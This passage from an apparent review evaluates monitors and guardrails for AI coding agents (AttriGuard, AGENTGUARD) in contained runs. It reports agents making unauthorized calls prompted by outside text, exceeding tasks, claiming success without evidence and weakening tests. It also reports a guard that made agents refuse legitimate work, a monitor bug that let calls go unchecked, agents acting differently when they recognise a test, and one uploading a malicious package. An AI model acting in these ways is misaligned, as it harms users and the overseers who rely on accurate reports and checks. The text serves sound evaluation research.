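The review blocks a larger share of the unauthorized calls it receives than of the authorized ones, but more than half of the unauthorized calls never reach it. Overall, AttriGuard blocked fewer unauthorized calls than authorized ones. With only 24 pairs, that difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the full system is stricter with unauthorized calls. An operator who evaluated the review only on the calls in its own log would report that it catches 85% of attacks, when the full system catches 36%. Auto mode's two stages create the same risk of overstating how many attacks are caught.

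Ahad and colleagues then ran agents on 14 tasks with AttriGuard on and off, five times in each setting. When outside text contradicted the user, the unauthorized result occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the defense and 2 of 70 with it. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals in these runs, and in 12 cases the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked 9 authorized proposals, and all 9 runs ended without the result the user wanted.

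Live runs also exposed a fault that single-action tests would have missed. In the version that Ahad and colleagues tested, some interventions caused AttriGuard to skip its check on the agent's next calls. Of 168 sensitive calls in guarded runs, 18 went unchecked, and two of these carried out the unauthorized action. The researchers noticed the fault only after the experiment and confirmed its cause in the code.

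### Learned instructions in 600 runs

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) tests a system that turns 461 documented failures of coding agents into 15 written rules, such as not weakening a test to make it pass. The system gives the agent the relevant rules as it works but doesn't intercept its actions. The evaluation used 100 other tasks, each containing a trap such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Code ran every task three times with the rules and three times without, each time in a fresh copy of the same container. Repeating the runs makes the comparison more reliable than one with single runs.

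With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behavior, such as exceeding the task or claiming success without evidence, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. Fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. However, in 19.3% of runs with the rules, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work that it could have done safely. Abnormal behavior occurred only without the rules in 41 tasks, only with them in 3, and in both conditions in 33. Three runs of one task tend to resemble each other, so Dai and Wang calculated the uncertainty from 100 tasks rather than 300 runs, and the improvement remained clear.

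Three people judged every run, but the transcripts contained the added rules, so the reviewers could tell which condition they were reading. Removing the rules from the transcripts would have kept this from influencing them. We also can't infer much about ordinary use from the 69%, since every task contained a trap.

### What a contained run leaves out

Running an agent in a container can reveal only the harm that can happen inside the container, where there are usually no people. A model plays the user instead, as in LeanGuard's customer-service tasks. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), simulated users are often too cooperative, which makes agents look more competent than they are, and a simulated environment can become less realistic during a run. A monitor that relies on the user to correct the agent could look better in such a test than in real work.

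An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. If it is more careful than usual, the unguarded runs will understate the harm the monitor has to stop. It could also be more reckless because it believes nothing is real, as Claude Mythos 5 may have been when it uploaded the malicious package. Running both conditions in the same environment doesn't remove this problem, because a refusal from the monitor may suggest to the agent that it is in a test.

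Measuring a monitor's effect on rare harm takes many runs. Suppose an agent does serious harm in one unguarded run in 1,000 and a monitor halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 47,000 runs in each condition. At the roughly $0.16 per run that Dai and Wang paid, 94,000 runs would cost about $15,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Reading them would be harder. A program can detect a deleted database by comparing files before and after, but reviewers would have to read the runs to find harm that a program can't detect. Dai and Wang's reviewers read 600 runs.
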